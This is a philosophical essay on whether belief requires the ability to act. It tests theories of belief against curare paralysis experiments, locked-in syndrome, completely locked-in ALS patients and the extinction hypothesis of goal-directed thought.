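# Belief without action: paralysis, locked-in syndrome and imagined thinkers that never act

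## What belief is, and why inaction is a test of it

Belief, as philosophers use the word, is the state of taking something to be true, whether or not one is thinking about it at the moment. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that the mug is on the desk, and people show them, if at all, by what they do. A man who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella. Suppose that an injury then paralyses him completely, so that he cannot walk, speak or move his eyes. He lies by a window and hears the rain. It seems obvious that he still believes it is raining, even though he does nothing about it.

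Believers who cannot act are an awkward case because many philosophers have explained belief in terms of action. On their theories, believing that it is raining is, at least in part, being ready to act as if it were, for example by taking an umbrella, calling the children in, or saying "yes" when someone asks. Action here means motor output, or any voluntary movement, including speech and eye movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses a recently paralysed person as an example in one of the two standard objections to such theories. If belief consists in readiness to act, an injury that ends all action ought to end the belief, or at least put it in doubt. If the belief survives, either the readiness also survives in some hidden form, or belief was never readiness to act. This choice matters in practice for paralysed patients. Philosophers have also posed it more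 sharply using imagined thinkers, such as Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, who think about the weather but cannot act.

### What the theories predict

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in the packet. Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. In its traditional form, which Ruth Barcan Marcus defended in 1990, these are dispositions to behave as though the thing were true. The paralysed man is a clear problem for this version. Its defender can reply that he would fetch the umbrella if his paralysis healed, but then the theory needs other "if" clauses (if he minds getting wet, if he thinks umbrellas work, if nobody has told him to stay in), and the list has no obvious end. This may be less damaging than it looks because, as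 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even respectable claims in physics often hold only when all else is equal.

Gilbert Ryle's 1949 book did much to start this tradition. In his best-known remark on belief, he wrote that someone who believes that the ice is thin is "prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". A person who cannot skate can still imagine disasters, so the remark does not quite fit Ryle's reputation as a behaviourist, someone for whom talk of the mind is really talk of outward behaviour. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist, and that dispositionalism amounts to behaviourism only for someone who thinks that behavioural dispositions are the only ones that matter.

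In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) treats the same passage as a precursor of a wider theory. Each belief has a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the cluster includes going to the fridge when one wants a beer, saying silently to oneself that there is beer, feeling surprise at an empty shelf, and concluding that there is something in the fridge. To believe something is to match its stereotype well enough, and no single disposition is necessary. Failures to match can be excused, and physical incapacity is one of Schwitzgebel's clear excuses. A fully excused failure does not count against the belief at all. So the paralysed man believes that it is raining, provided that he would still be surprised to learn that the street was dry.

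Schwitzgebel offers no firm rule for telling excuses from real departures, and doubts that one exists. The nearest thing to a rule is that an excused failure is limited in scope and duration. If a gunman forbids Joe to mention the beer, Joe behaves normally again once the gunman leaves. Total and permanent paralysis has no such limits. The verdict that the paralysed man still has his beliefs rests on his thinking and feeling as before. That is a reasonable basis, but it considerably weakens the connection between belief and action.

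Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition ties belief closely to action and defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to do what would tend to get it if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, in Stalnaker's words as quoted in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), is "to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires" in a world where that thing and all one's other beliefs are true. The man who wants to stay dry and believes that it is raining is disposed to do what would keep him dry in the rain. Feelings and silent remarks play no part in the definition. If the paralysed man keeps his dispositions to act, and the injury only stops them from showing, he believes what he did before. If the injury has destroyed them, he has neither beliefs nor desires, because the definition makes each depend on the other.

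Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. David Armstrong and David Lewis were among its founders. Lewis, writing in 1972, treated a mental state as whatever state occupies a certain causal role, with links to what the senses take in and to motor responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four links that philosophers have often put into the role of belief:

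1. Reasoning from things one already believes typically causes it.
2. Attentive perception in good conditions typically causes it.
3. Together with a desire, it typically causes an intention to act.
4. In conditions that favour sincerity, it typically leads to an assertion.

The paralysed man can't say that it is raining, but he hears the rain and so believes it is raining. He infers that the washing is getting wet, and he may even form the intention to bring it in, though he can't move his arm to do so. A functionalist, who defines belief by its typical causes and effects, including other mental states, therefore has more grounds for saying that he believes it is raining than a traditional dispositionalist, who defines belief by its outward effects alone. But the functionalist's case depends largely on whether "typical" means typical of this man or typical of people.

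Interpretationism gives the least support for saying that the paralysed man has beliefs. On this view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires explains its behaviour well. In Daniel Dennett's version, doing so reveals patterns that physics alone would miss. If a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains all of these actions. A motionless body seems to show no such pattern, and physics is enough to predict that it will stay still. Donald Davidson asked whether an observer could in principle work out a being's language and beliefs from its behaviour in its surroundings. His view also covers beings that are only disposed to behave in such ways, so the paralysed man could still count as a believer if he keeps that disposition.

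According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor took these states to be sentences in an inner code, the "language of thought". An injury that disconnects the muscles need not affect the inner sentence, so on this view the man still believes. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue against Schwitzgebel that dispositions are effects of beliefs and evidence for them, not what beliefs consist in. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may stay in bed or leap out of it, depending on whether there is a train to catch. The umbrella is a favourable example because most people want to keep dry, but someone setting off on a ten-kilometre run leaves it at home. These cases are strong evidence against attaching a list of behaviours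 to each belief separately. They seem to be weaker evidence against Stalnaker's definition, which covers all of a person's beliefs and desires at once.

Representationalism also ties belief to action. For Fodor, an inner sentence counts as a belief only if it is ready to be used in working out how to reach a goal. Fred Dretske, another representationalist, held that belief requires systems that are ready to guide behaviour and that come partly from learning. An adult with a recent injury plausibly passes both tests, but a thinker whose inner states have never guided anything may not.

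### Masked and absent dispositions

Several of these verdicts depend on whether the man is still ready to act when his readiness can have no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) uses the stock example of a fragile glass in protective packing. Someone strikes the box and the glass does not break. Most people would still call the glass fragile, since the packing stops the blow from breaking it but does not change the glass itself. The disposition to break is present but masked. A steel cup in the same packing also survives the blow, but it has no such disposition. Without the packing, the blow would break only the glass.

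The packed glass is a problem for the simplest account of dispositions, on which a thing has a disposition if and only if it would give the response if the conditions arose. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) rejects that account because of a different example, due to C. B. Martin, in which a live wire is connected to a device that makes it dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but it would never pass current to anything that touched it, because the conditions for showing the disposition also remove it. An illness that cuts the path from brain to muscle resembles the packing, while one that wiped out a belief whenever the patient began to act on it would resemble the device.

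Treating paralysis as packing is probably the best option for anyone who defines belief by action. But Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual description of the glass. They hold that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not disposed to break when struck. By the same reasoning, the man is disposed to take his umbrella if he is not paralysed, but not disposed to take it. This disposition is weaker but still real, and it is hard to see why it should be too weak for belief.

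A more serious worry is that packing is outside the glass and can be removed, whereas paralysis is inside the man and may last for life. Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* is about rule-following, but its argument also applies to paralysis. In their view, a person does not have a disposition if the person's own contrary dispositions would stop it from showing and some of that interference is both internal and relatively permanent. Lauren Ashwell, however, argued in 2010 that a berry with poisonous flesh and an indigestible skin is still poisonous, even though the skin is part of the berry. Philosophers have not settled the matter. For paralysis, the answer also depends on whether the disposition belongs to the man or to his brain. A break in the spinal cord is inside the man but outside his brain, so it is an external obstacle if the disposition belongs to the brain. That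 reply is not available when the damage is in the brain itself.

### What is in doubt about a silent thinker

The man's wife, sitting beside him, cannot tell whether he believes that it is raining. How anyone else could know of his state is a separate question from whether the state is a belief and what it is about. His silence and stillness directly limit what others can know. They bear on whether he believes only if we assume a theory on which belief depends on behaviour, and interpretationists come closest to holding such a theory.

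Whether a state is a belief and what it is about can also be separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one position on which a state's causal role determines that it represents something, but does not fully determine what it represents. Ruth Millikan and others have argued that history also matters, so two states with exactly the same causal role could represent different things because evolution or learning shaped them differently. It might then be beyond reasonable doubt that a thinker has beliefs, but unclear whether those beliefs are about rain.

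### How much action belief requires

The claim that belief needs action comes in at least three strengths.

*Present-ability requirement*: A thinker has beliefs only if it is able to act now.

*Past-ability requirement*: A thinker has beliefs only if it is able to act now or was able to act at some earlier time.

Under the typical-kind requirement, a thinker has beliefs only if normal members of its kind act on theirs. The thinker itself need not be able to act on its beliefs.

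Each states a necessary condition for belief, so none implies that everything that can act has beliefs. In all of them, "act" means motor output. Doing a sum in one's head does not count, because if it did, almost any thinker would meet the condition.

Under the present-ability requirement, the paralysed man has no beliefs. Under the past-ability requirement, he may have them, because he used to carry umbrellas. Under the typical-kind requirement, he may also have them, but because of the kind he belongs to rather than his own past. Lewis used similar reasoning about pain in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), which imagines a madman whose pain has the wrong causes and effects. Lewis argued that the madman is still in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the population he belongs to. In choosing the population, Lewis gave weight to whether it is ours, whether the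 individual belongs to it, whether he is unexceptional in it, and whether it is a natural kind such as a species.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extended the idea to belief using the example of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. A defective 58C can be in the same state without the state having its usual effects. Someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to interpret the state as a stored number, but Lewis held that the number is still in the register, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally. Similarly, a man might believe himself a fool because he is in the state that amounts to that belief in human beings generally, even if the best interpretation of him in isolation would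 not include it.

The defective calculator meets the typical-kind requirement even if it has never worked. A human being who has never been able to move likewise meets that requirement, but fails the past-ability requirement.

| Thinker | Present ability | Past ability | Typical kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who can fetch his umbrella | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| The same man after total paralysis | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |
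| A human being who has never been able to move | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
| A member of a kind that never moves | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A freak of that kind that can move | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |

The freak shows that the typical-kind requirement is not always the most lenient of the set. It would be strange to deny beliefs to a creature that acts on them just because its relatives do not. Lewis could class the freak with another kind, but he conceded that his criteria for choosing the kind do not settle every hard case, and that what the individual believes may be indeterminate when they don't.

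Lewis knew that appealing to others raises the question of why a man's beliefs should depend on what goes on in somebody else. He answered that the state itself is wholly inside the man, but whether it counts as a belief depends partly on others of his kind. A state may fail entirely to play its role in an individual, but such failures must be uncommon. His account therefore allows a patient who cannot act to have beliefs if most people can act, but it gives no grounds for attributing beliefs to a kind in which nobody ever acts. Edward Elliott's draft *Of Mice and Madmen* raises a different objection. Facts about what is typical in a population stay the same if individuals swap states. Elliott argues that Lewis's method therefore lets an interpreter assign anyone any consistent set of beliefs and desires. The objection suggests that typical roles alone cannot settle what an individual believes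 and desires, though Elliott does not conclude that Lewis's sort of functionalism is false.

### Four facts about each thinker

What a case proves depends on whether the thinker senses anything, whether it has ever acted, and whether it still tries to act. Without behaviour, perception is half of what functionalists have to go on. Whether the thinker has ever acted decides if it meets the past-ability requirement, and may affect what its states are about. Whether it still tries to act shows how much of the chain from belief to movement is intact. A patient who tries to lift a hand and fails has lost only the last step, and the comparison with the packed glass suits that patient better than one who has stopped trying.

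The remaining fact is whether any output reaches the world, which is not quite the same as whether the body moves. A brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into a signal such as a letter or a yes or no, can carry an answer out of a motionless body. Whether giving that answer counts as acting is open to argument, as it is for a language model that produces only text. The man at the window hears the rain, carried umbrellas for years and, we can suppose, still tries to get up. He lacks only the output, so he is about the mildest case of a believer who cannot act.

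## Drug-induced paralysis and locked-in syndrome

### Curare and the muscular theory of thought

Curare is a plant poison that South American hunters put on their arrows. It blocks the signal from nerve to muscle, so the victim goes limp and then stops breathing. By the 1940s anaesthetists were using a purified form, d-tubocurarine, to relax patients' muscles during surgery. They did not know whether it also acted on the brain. A patient who lay still during an operation might be unconscious, or awake and unable to say so.

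In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues give him curare while he was fully awake. He took about two and a half times the dose that stops breathing, and they ventilated him until it wore off. Afterwards he said he had been conscious throughout, and he could describe what had happened around him. Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, note that Smith's team found no effect on memory or thinking, and that later experiments with curare and with succinylcholine, another paralysing drug, had similar results.

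Smith's team wanted to learn about the drug, but psychologists remember the experiment as evidence against John B. Watson's theory of thought. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, had proposed that thinking is largely silent speech, made up of tiny movements of the larynx, tongue and other muscles. If he was right, a completely paralysed man could not think, but Smith continued to think while paralysed. A single subject is enough to refute the theory because it implies that thought without movement is impossible, not just unusual.

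A follower of Watson could instead identify thinking with the commands that the brain sends to the muscles, which curare does not stop, but that would abandon the muscular theory and make thinking a process in the brain that usually has effects in the throat. Smith's result does not refute the theories of belief in the previous section, because they require at most a readiness to act, which the drug could have masked.

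Smith's experiment also doesn't affect the dispositions to feel that Schwitzgebel includes in belief. Someone who cannot move can still manifest these fully. Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024), in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*, collected accounts from colleagues who had volunteered to be paralysed. According to a summary in the blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, the volunteers felt a profound heaviness under succinylcholine, while rocuronium felt like lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was common, and one volunteer "honestly felt" that death was coming. Whitham's volunteers, by contrast, were relaxed and curious, and Whitham and colleagues cite a 1993 study of complete blockade by George Topulos and others as evidence that planned paralysis can be pleasant if the ventilation is good. The drugs and the way the experimenters prepared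 people may each explain part of the difference. In either case, the volunteers responded with fear or calm to what they took their situation to be.

### Trying without moving

A belief leads to movement through an attempt to move. Drug experiments are a good way to study these attempts, because a paralysed volunteer can try to follow an instruction and report on the attempt an hour later.

Whitham and colleagues paralysed six volunteers with 20 mg of cisatracurium and put them on a ventilator. Electrodes detected no activity in the eye muscles. An investigator held the volunteers' eyelids open and asked them to look back and forth between the faces of people to their left and right. Their eyes stayed still, but four of the six saw whichever face they were trying to look at as clearly as if they were looking straight at it. A fifth saw the whole scene swing in the direction of the attempted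 eye movement, and the sixth noticed nothing. The clarity was probably an illusion, because when the team held up a printed sentence, one volunteer could read only the few words in the middle.

The effect was stronger in the dark, with a single point of light straight ahead. To four volunteers, the light seemed to move the way they were trying to look, although neither it nor their eyes moved. Three of them could steer this apparent movement well enough to draw circles, triangles and a spiral, but not finely enough to write a signature.

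John Stevens and colleagues had reported a less clear-cut version of this in 1976. Their fully paralysed subject tried to shift his gaze in good light, and the scene seemed to be somewhere else, although he hadn't seen it move. He called the change "not necessarily visual in nature". Seeing the world jump seems to be the exception in full paralysis and good light. It happened to one of Whitham's six subjects, though people sometimes cite Stevens for the claim that the world jumps when a paralysed person tries to look aside.

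The usual explanation is that the brain uses a copy of each command to the eyes to work out where they are pointing. If the command is to look left and the light is still in the centre of the view, the light must have moved left too. Whitham and colleagues take their results as strong evidence for such a copy, though they concede that a practised skill of looking might explain the results without one.

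To one volunteer, the light seemed to stay still when the volunteer tried to look away from it, but it seemed to move when the volunteer tried to look at the people who had been standing to the left and right before the lights went out. The volunteer couldn't see these people but believed they were there, and that belief gave the attempt its direction. The link that functionalists describe from belief and desire to intention was working normally in someone with no motor output at all.

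It is less clear what trying to move feels like. In *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* (1993), Gandevia and colleagues paralysed three people with atracurium. When the participants tried to move a limb, they felt strong effort, "as if trying to move an object of immense weight". They also had illusions, such as a finger slowly straightening as they tried to bend it. In *What do fully paralyzed awake humans feel when they attempt to move?* (1993), Lansing and Banzett asked four paralysed volunteers to breathe in and to bend their thumbs as hard as they could. All were sure that they had tried, and one said, "I know my brain tried", but none felt force, heaviness or great effort.

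Part of the disagreement may come from signals that still reached the brain from the muscles. Gandevia's team suspected that atracurium had not blocked all of these, and when they also cut off the blood supply, the illusions disappeared but the experience of trying remained. Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, uses both experiments to argue that people do not learn that they are trying by comparing the movement they expected with the movement they got, since there was no movement to compare. Drawing also on brain stimulation studies, he concludes that the brain activity behind the experience of trying is part of what directs action. The testimony of seven paralysed people is limited evidence for that conclusion, and Shepherd admits that nobody yet has a precise account of the brain activity involved. The more modest conclusion, that a person can try to move without moving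 and know that they are trying, looks secure.

EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can strengthen the evidence that paralysed people still try to move, because it doesn't rely on their own reports. Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, paralysed one forearm in each of four volunteers, using a tourniquet to keep the drug out of the rest of the body. The volunteers tried to move the hand for three seconds each time they heard a cue. A computer program distinguished attempts from rest in 81% of trials with 30 electrodes and 84% with nine, compared with 50% expected by chance. It did about as well when trained only on real movements made before the injection, so failed attempts to move look much like successful ones on EEG.

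Measures that do not ask the person to do anything have a worse record. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings that a laboratory in Adelaide had made of six volunteers between 2006 and 2008. They trained programs to tell normal wakefulness from deep sedation, then tested the programs on recordings of people who were awake and paralysed. A program that used the complexity of the signal classified every segment of these recordings as unaware. One that used alpha power, the strength of brain rhythms at roughly ten cycles a second, classified 93% correctly. The problem was that electrical activity from muscles leaks into scalp recordings, so several measures meant to detect awareness without relying on behaviour had partly been measuring muscle activity.

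Trying is still not motor output, though, so it no more meets the present-ability requirement than doing a sum in one's head does.

### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome resembles what curare did to Smith, but it comes from damage to the brainstem and is often permanent. Fred Plum and Jerome Posner named it in 1966 (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome*, 2009). The usual cause is a stroke in the front part of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem. The stroke severs the fibres that carry commands from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to the limbs, face and throat. The cortex is usually undamaged. Patients can usually still raise their eyelids and move their eyes up and down, because the commands for those movements leave the brainstem above the damage.

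In the classic form, the patient keeps only these eye and eyelid movements. In the incomplete form, the patient also keeps or regains some other movement, such as that of a finger or the head. In the total form, the patient cannot move even the eyes. All forms are rare. The review *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* reports that Norway, with 5.5 million people, had 51 patients with the complete or incomplete syndrome in 2021.

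Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor-in-chief of the French magazine *Elle*, had a stroke in December 1995, at 43. He woke from a coma some weeks later able to move only his left eyelid. A helper recited the alphabet with the most common letters first, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted. He composed each passage of *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* in his head, then dictated it this way. The book describes his hospital, visitors, memories and opinions, and he surely believed most of what he put into it.

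Philippe Vigand's doctors took him for a vegetable until his wife noticed that he blinked in reply to her. When a speech therapist asked him what two and two made, he blinked four times. Julia Tavalaro's awareness went unnoticed for much longer. After she had a brain haemorrhage in 1966, staff at a New York care home called her "the vegetable", and her family did not see her try to smile at a dirty joke until 1973. She later used her eyes to spell out her memories of those years. Such delays are common. In a survey of 44 French patients described by Gosseries and colleagues, diagnosis took 78 days on average, and relatives were more often the first to realise that the patient was conscious (55%) than doctors were (23%).

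Tavalaro's case is awkward for an interpretationist who lets a person's beliefs depend on how people actually interpret her, because she already believed that she was in a hospital before her family noticed her smile. An interpretationist who asks only what an ideal observer could have worked out can explain her case more easily. Tavalaro could move her eyes all along, so someone could have tried a code with them and discovered the beliefs that the staff didn't know she had.

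Patients today have better equipment. In *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?*, van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people, seven with the incomplete form and one who had recovered, in written exchanges that lasted 23 to 79 days. The interviewees used letter boards, eye-trackers, switches, head-controlled mice and, in one case, a laser pointer fixed to a pair of glasses. Many patients also regain a little movement. The French patients' association surveyed 95 patients and found that 92% had recovered some control of the head.

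### How intact the mind is

Locked-in syndrome is usually described as an intact mind in a motionless body. The evidence that the mind is intact is decent but thin. Early reports covered one or two patients each and mostly found normal language, memory and reasoning. Caroline Schnakers and others then adapted standard tests so that patients could answer with their eyes. Gosseries and colleagues show results for six patients, whose attention, memory, language and planning did not differ significantly from those of 40 healthy people. A fuller study of ten long-term survivors found normal verbal intelligence in all of them, but five did poorly on one or more tests. Three of the five had additional damage in the cortex or thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the other two showed only weakness or tiredness on one or two tasks.

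Two other studies found cognitive impairment, so it is probably too strong to say that a stroke confined to the brainstem leaves thinking intact, even in patients whose cortex looks healthy. In *Evidence of persisting cognitive impairment in a case series of patients*, Rousseaux and colleagues (2009) gave nine locked-in patients 19 short tests that needed only yes-or-no answers, and compared them with 16 healthy people and seven patients with damage at the front of the brain. The locked-in patients had trouble recognising sounds, following complex sentences, remembering where things had been, doing mental arithmetic and solving problems. Four of the nine did badly on at least three tests, and the site of the damage did not explain which four. In *A Clinical Research Study of Cognitive Dysfunction and Affective Impairment*, Fu, Lu and colleagues (2017) found mild impairment in 34 people with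 strokes confined to the brainstem, who were not selected for being locked in.

Failing some of these tests hardly matters for belief, because someone who loses the thread of a long sentence still believes that it is Tuesday. A patient who could not pass any of them would be a harder case, but such a patient could not take part. This limits the whole literature, since every one of these studies needs patients to signal yes and no and so can only include people who still have some motor output.

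Being unable to move might also affect thought itself. To judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand, people seem to imagine turning their own hand to match it. Conson and colleagues (2008), in *Selective motor imagery defect in patients with locked-in syndrome*, found that locked-in patients were much worse at this than healthy people, but just as good at mentally rotating abstract objects. Francesca Pistoia and colleagues reported in 2010 that locked-in patients also had difficulty recognising negative facial expressions. Some psychologists think that people read a face partly by faintly copying it, which would make this deficit similar to the one with hands.

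Conson and colleagues suggest that the damage to the pons both cut the brain off from the muscles and broke a circuit that the brain uses to represent parts of the body, probably the one between the parietal lobes and the cerebellum. If so, the stroke directly caused the patients' difficulty in imagining hand movements. The alternative is that people who can't move a hand gradually lose the ability to think about hands. Testing people who have been paralysed for years by damage to nerves outside the brain would help to decide between these explanations. Either way, the loss is narrow, and a patient who cannot easily imagine turning a hand may still believe that the hand is cold, that it has five fingers and that it has not moved since the stroke.

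### The dispute over embodied cognition

According to theories of embodied cognition, thinking depends on the body as well as the brain and, in some versions, partly consists of what the body does. Paralysed people who can think are an obvious problem for these theories, and philosophers have argued for years about how serious the problem is.

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed in 2001 that seeing is a way of exploring the world, guided by a practical grasp of how things will look as one moves. Someone who sees a mug has a sense of how its handle would come into view from the other side. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa used neuromuscular blockade to argue against theories of this type. A volunteer under complete blockade explores nothing, yet sees and hears, and can describe afterwards what happened. Adams and Aizawa conclude that movement may help cause perception but is not part of it. In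 their view, defenders of embodiment repeatedly go from claiming that movement helps cause perception to claiming that it is part of perception.

A defender of the theory could reply that it requires knowledge of how movement changes the view, and curare does not erase knowledge. Whitham and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers who drew with the light may have been using this knowledge. But such knowledge seems to be stored in the brain, which weakens the reply. O'Regan and Noë also require a perceiver to be "capable of exercising mastery" of the rules that link movement to sight, and in one plain sense a person under curare cannot do this. They can avoid the objection by reading "capable" loosely, so that a temporary block doesn't count, but then the body has a much smaller role in the theory than it first appeared to have.

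Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, raise the same problem for three embodied theories, one of which they favour. They argue that O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor approach has trouble accounting for locked-in patients, as does the extended-mind approach, which holds that a notebook or a computer can be part of someone's mind if it plays the right role. In their view, these two theories either fail to explain how a patient's thinking still involves the body, or succeed only by giving the body a historical role, as something the patient once used.

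Accepting this position would defeat Kyselo and Di Paolo's purpose, because they want the body to matter now. But it is a respectable account of belief, and it is close to the past-ability requirement. Tyler Millhouse and colleagues remarked in 2022 that locked-in patients can go on using concepts they have already acquired. Bauby learned what rain was by getting wet, running for cover and hearing people talk about it, and he did not need to do any of this again to think about rain. His case doesn't show whether he could have learned it without ever having moved. Cases of people who have hardly moved since birth bear more directly on that question.

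Kyselo and Di Paolo favour enactivism. For an enactivist, the body is primarily a living system that keeps itself going, and cognition is "sense-making", the way such a system deals with its surroundings according to what matters to it. Moving the limbs is only one form of sense-making. Tavalaro wrote of lying awake all night in the dark, in pain from head to foot, hoping that someone would come. Her surroundings mattered to her a great deal, so she easily counts as a thinker under a theory that locates agency in sense-making.

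The worry is that enactivism passes the test by changing what "body" means. Most people who hear that the body is crucial to thought take this to include arms, legs and a voice. If paralysis can take away the use of all of these without reducing embodiment in the relevant sense, then no case of paralysis could count against the theory. Enactivists can fairly answer that they defined the body as a self-maintaining system before anyone confronted them with locked-in patients, so they didn't change the definition to avoid the objection. But that definition makes their theory more about being alive than about moving, and it doesn't support the claim that belief needs motor output. If anything, an enactivist who accepts that these patients think ought to reject that claim.

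### Where the obstacle is

The drugged volunteers are a problem for the present-ability requirement, but how serious a problem depends on what "able to act now" means. Read strictly, the requirement implies that Smith lost every belief he had when the curare took hold, including the belief that he was Scott Smith, and got them all back as it wore off. A defender could accept this and say that Smith's brain merely stored information, which became belief again when he recovered. Smith's own report can't refute that, because he gave it after recovering. Better evidence is that volunteers understood requests, remembered where people were standing and tried to look at them while paralyzed. Calling these states "stored information" seems to add nothing except protection for the requirement.

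Read loosely, "able" includes abilities that are temporarily blocked, as a pianist can play the piano even when there isn't one in the room. On this reading Smith could act all along, so he met the requirement and his case does not test it. This reading is more natural for a dispositionalist. Curare blocks Smith's ability to act much as packing a fragile glass in foam keeps it from breaking. The drug works where nerve meets muscle, outside the brain, and wears off within the hour. Even Handfield and Bird, who deny that a disposition survives when the interference is internal and relatively permanent, have no reason to deny that Smith's survives.

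Locked-in syndrome is a harder case for the packing comparison on both counts, because the damage is in the brain and often lasts for life. A defender of the comparison would have to say that the patient's dispositions belong to the parts of the brain above the pons, which isn't absurd but begins to look like special pleading. Most patients don't require this defence, because they can blink voluntarily and, with an agreed code, express any belief they can put into words. Bauby could no longer take an umbrella, but by blinking one eyelid he could tell someone that it was raining and ask them to close the window. He therefore had more than a masked readiness to act, and he met the present-ability requirement.

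The volunteers could not act at all but were sure to recover, while Bauby's injury was permanent but left him some ability to act. All of them had moved normally for years before they were paralysed, so they easily meet the past-ability requirement and cannot show whether it is true. A patient who cannot move their eyes either, and has no prospect of recovery, would be a much harder case for the idea that belief requires a present ability to act.

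## Patients who cannot move at all

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles. A patient who accepts a ventilator can live for years after losing the ability to speak and breathe unaided, usually signalling with the eyes as Bauby did, but in some patients the eye muscles fail too. In *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients*, Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) describe the completely locked-in state as total paralysis, including the eyes, in someone who is still conscious. Unlike Smith's paralysis, this kind doesn't wear off. Such a patient can probably still hear the rain but cannot blink.

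Describing a patient who cannot move at all as "still conscious" is an assumption, because nobody at the bedside can check. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* (2025) describes two men with end-stage ALS who had lost all communication three and nine months before the first recordings. Their doctors suspected the completely locked-in state, but the researchers concluded that the men had a disorder of consciousness.

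The boundary between the completely locked-in state and ordinary locked-in syndrome is also vague. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) note in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* that doctors have no agreed clinical definition, and that the usual criterion is whether the patient has any means of communicating. By that criterion, a patient can no longer count as completely locked-in because someone builds a better device.

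### The extinction hypothesis

In 1999 Niels Birbaumer's group at the University of Tübingen presented a patient with ALS who had learned to spell by changing his brain waves to move a cursor on a screen. Similar interfaces worked for other patients who could still move their eyes, but not for those who were completely locked in. In *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, Kübler and Birbaumer (2008) pooled results from 29 patients with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases. They concluded that EEG interfaces gave no interpretable communication in completely locked-in patients, according to Okahara, Takano and colleagues (2018) in *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*. In their subtitle, Kübler and Birbaumer asked whether goal-directed thinking had become extinct in these people.

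In the psychology of learning, extinction is the gradual loss of a learned behaviour that is no longer rewarded, as when a rat gives up pressing a lever that has stopped delivering food. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, explain how Birbaumer's group applies this to thought. A stimulus prompts a response, and any difference between the response's expected and actual effects changes how the person plans the next one. A thirsty man thinks of asking for water, asks, and drinks. If he is completely paralysed, he thinks of asking many times a day, for months, and no water comes. According to the hypothesis, he gradually stops making such plans, and his goal-directed ideas disappear with them.

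The extinction hypothesis draws on an older motor theory of thought. Margaret Washburn argued in 1916 that all thought originates in movements, some of them too small to see, and Birbaumer defends a theory of this type in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (2024). Smith's experiment with curare counts against Watson's version but not against the extinction hypothesis, which is about people whose intentions have had no effect for months or years.

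Birbaumer also relies on Edward Taub's experiments with monkeys. Taub cut the nerves that carried sensation from one arm but left the nerves to its muscles intact. The monkeys could still move the arm, but they stopped using it. When Taub tied down the good arm for several weeks, they started using the other one again after many failures. Birbaumer thinks thought may lapse through a similar "learned non-use". If so, the outlook is less bleak than "extinction" suggests, because the monkeys recovered the movement. Rats that have stopped pressing a lever also often press it again after a rest. A patient might likewise have stopped planning without losing the capacity to plan.

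It is also unclear how much belief would disappear. A man who has given up on asking for water may still believe that his mouth is dry and that it is raining. His case is difficult on Stalnaker's definition, which doesn't allow beliefs without desires, but on most other theories he could still have beliefs after losing his plans. Paralysis also doesn't stop thoughts from having effects inside the head. Remembering the first line of a song brings back the second, and doing a sum produces an answer. These results should provide some reward for thinking.

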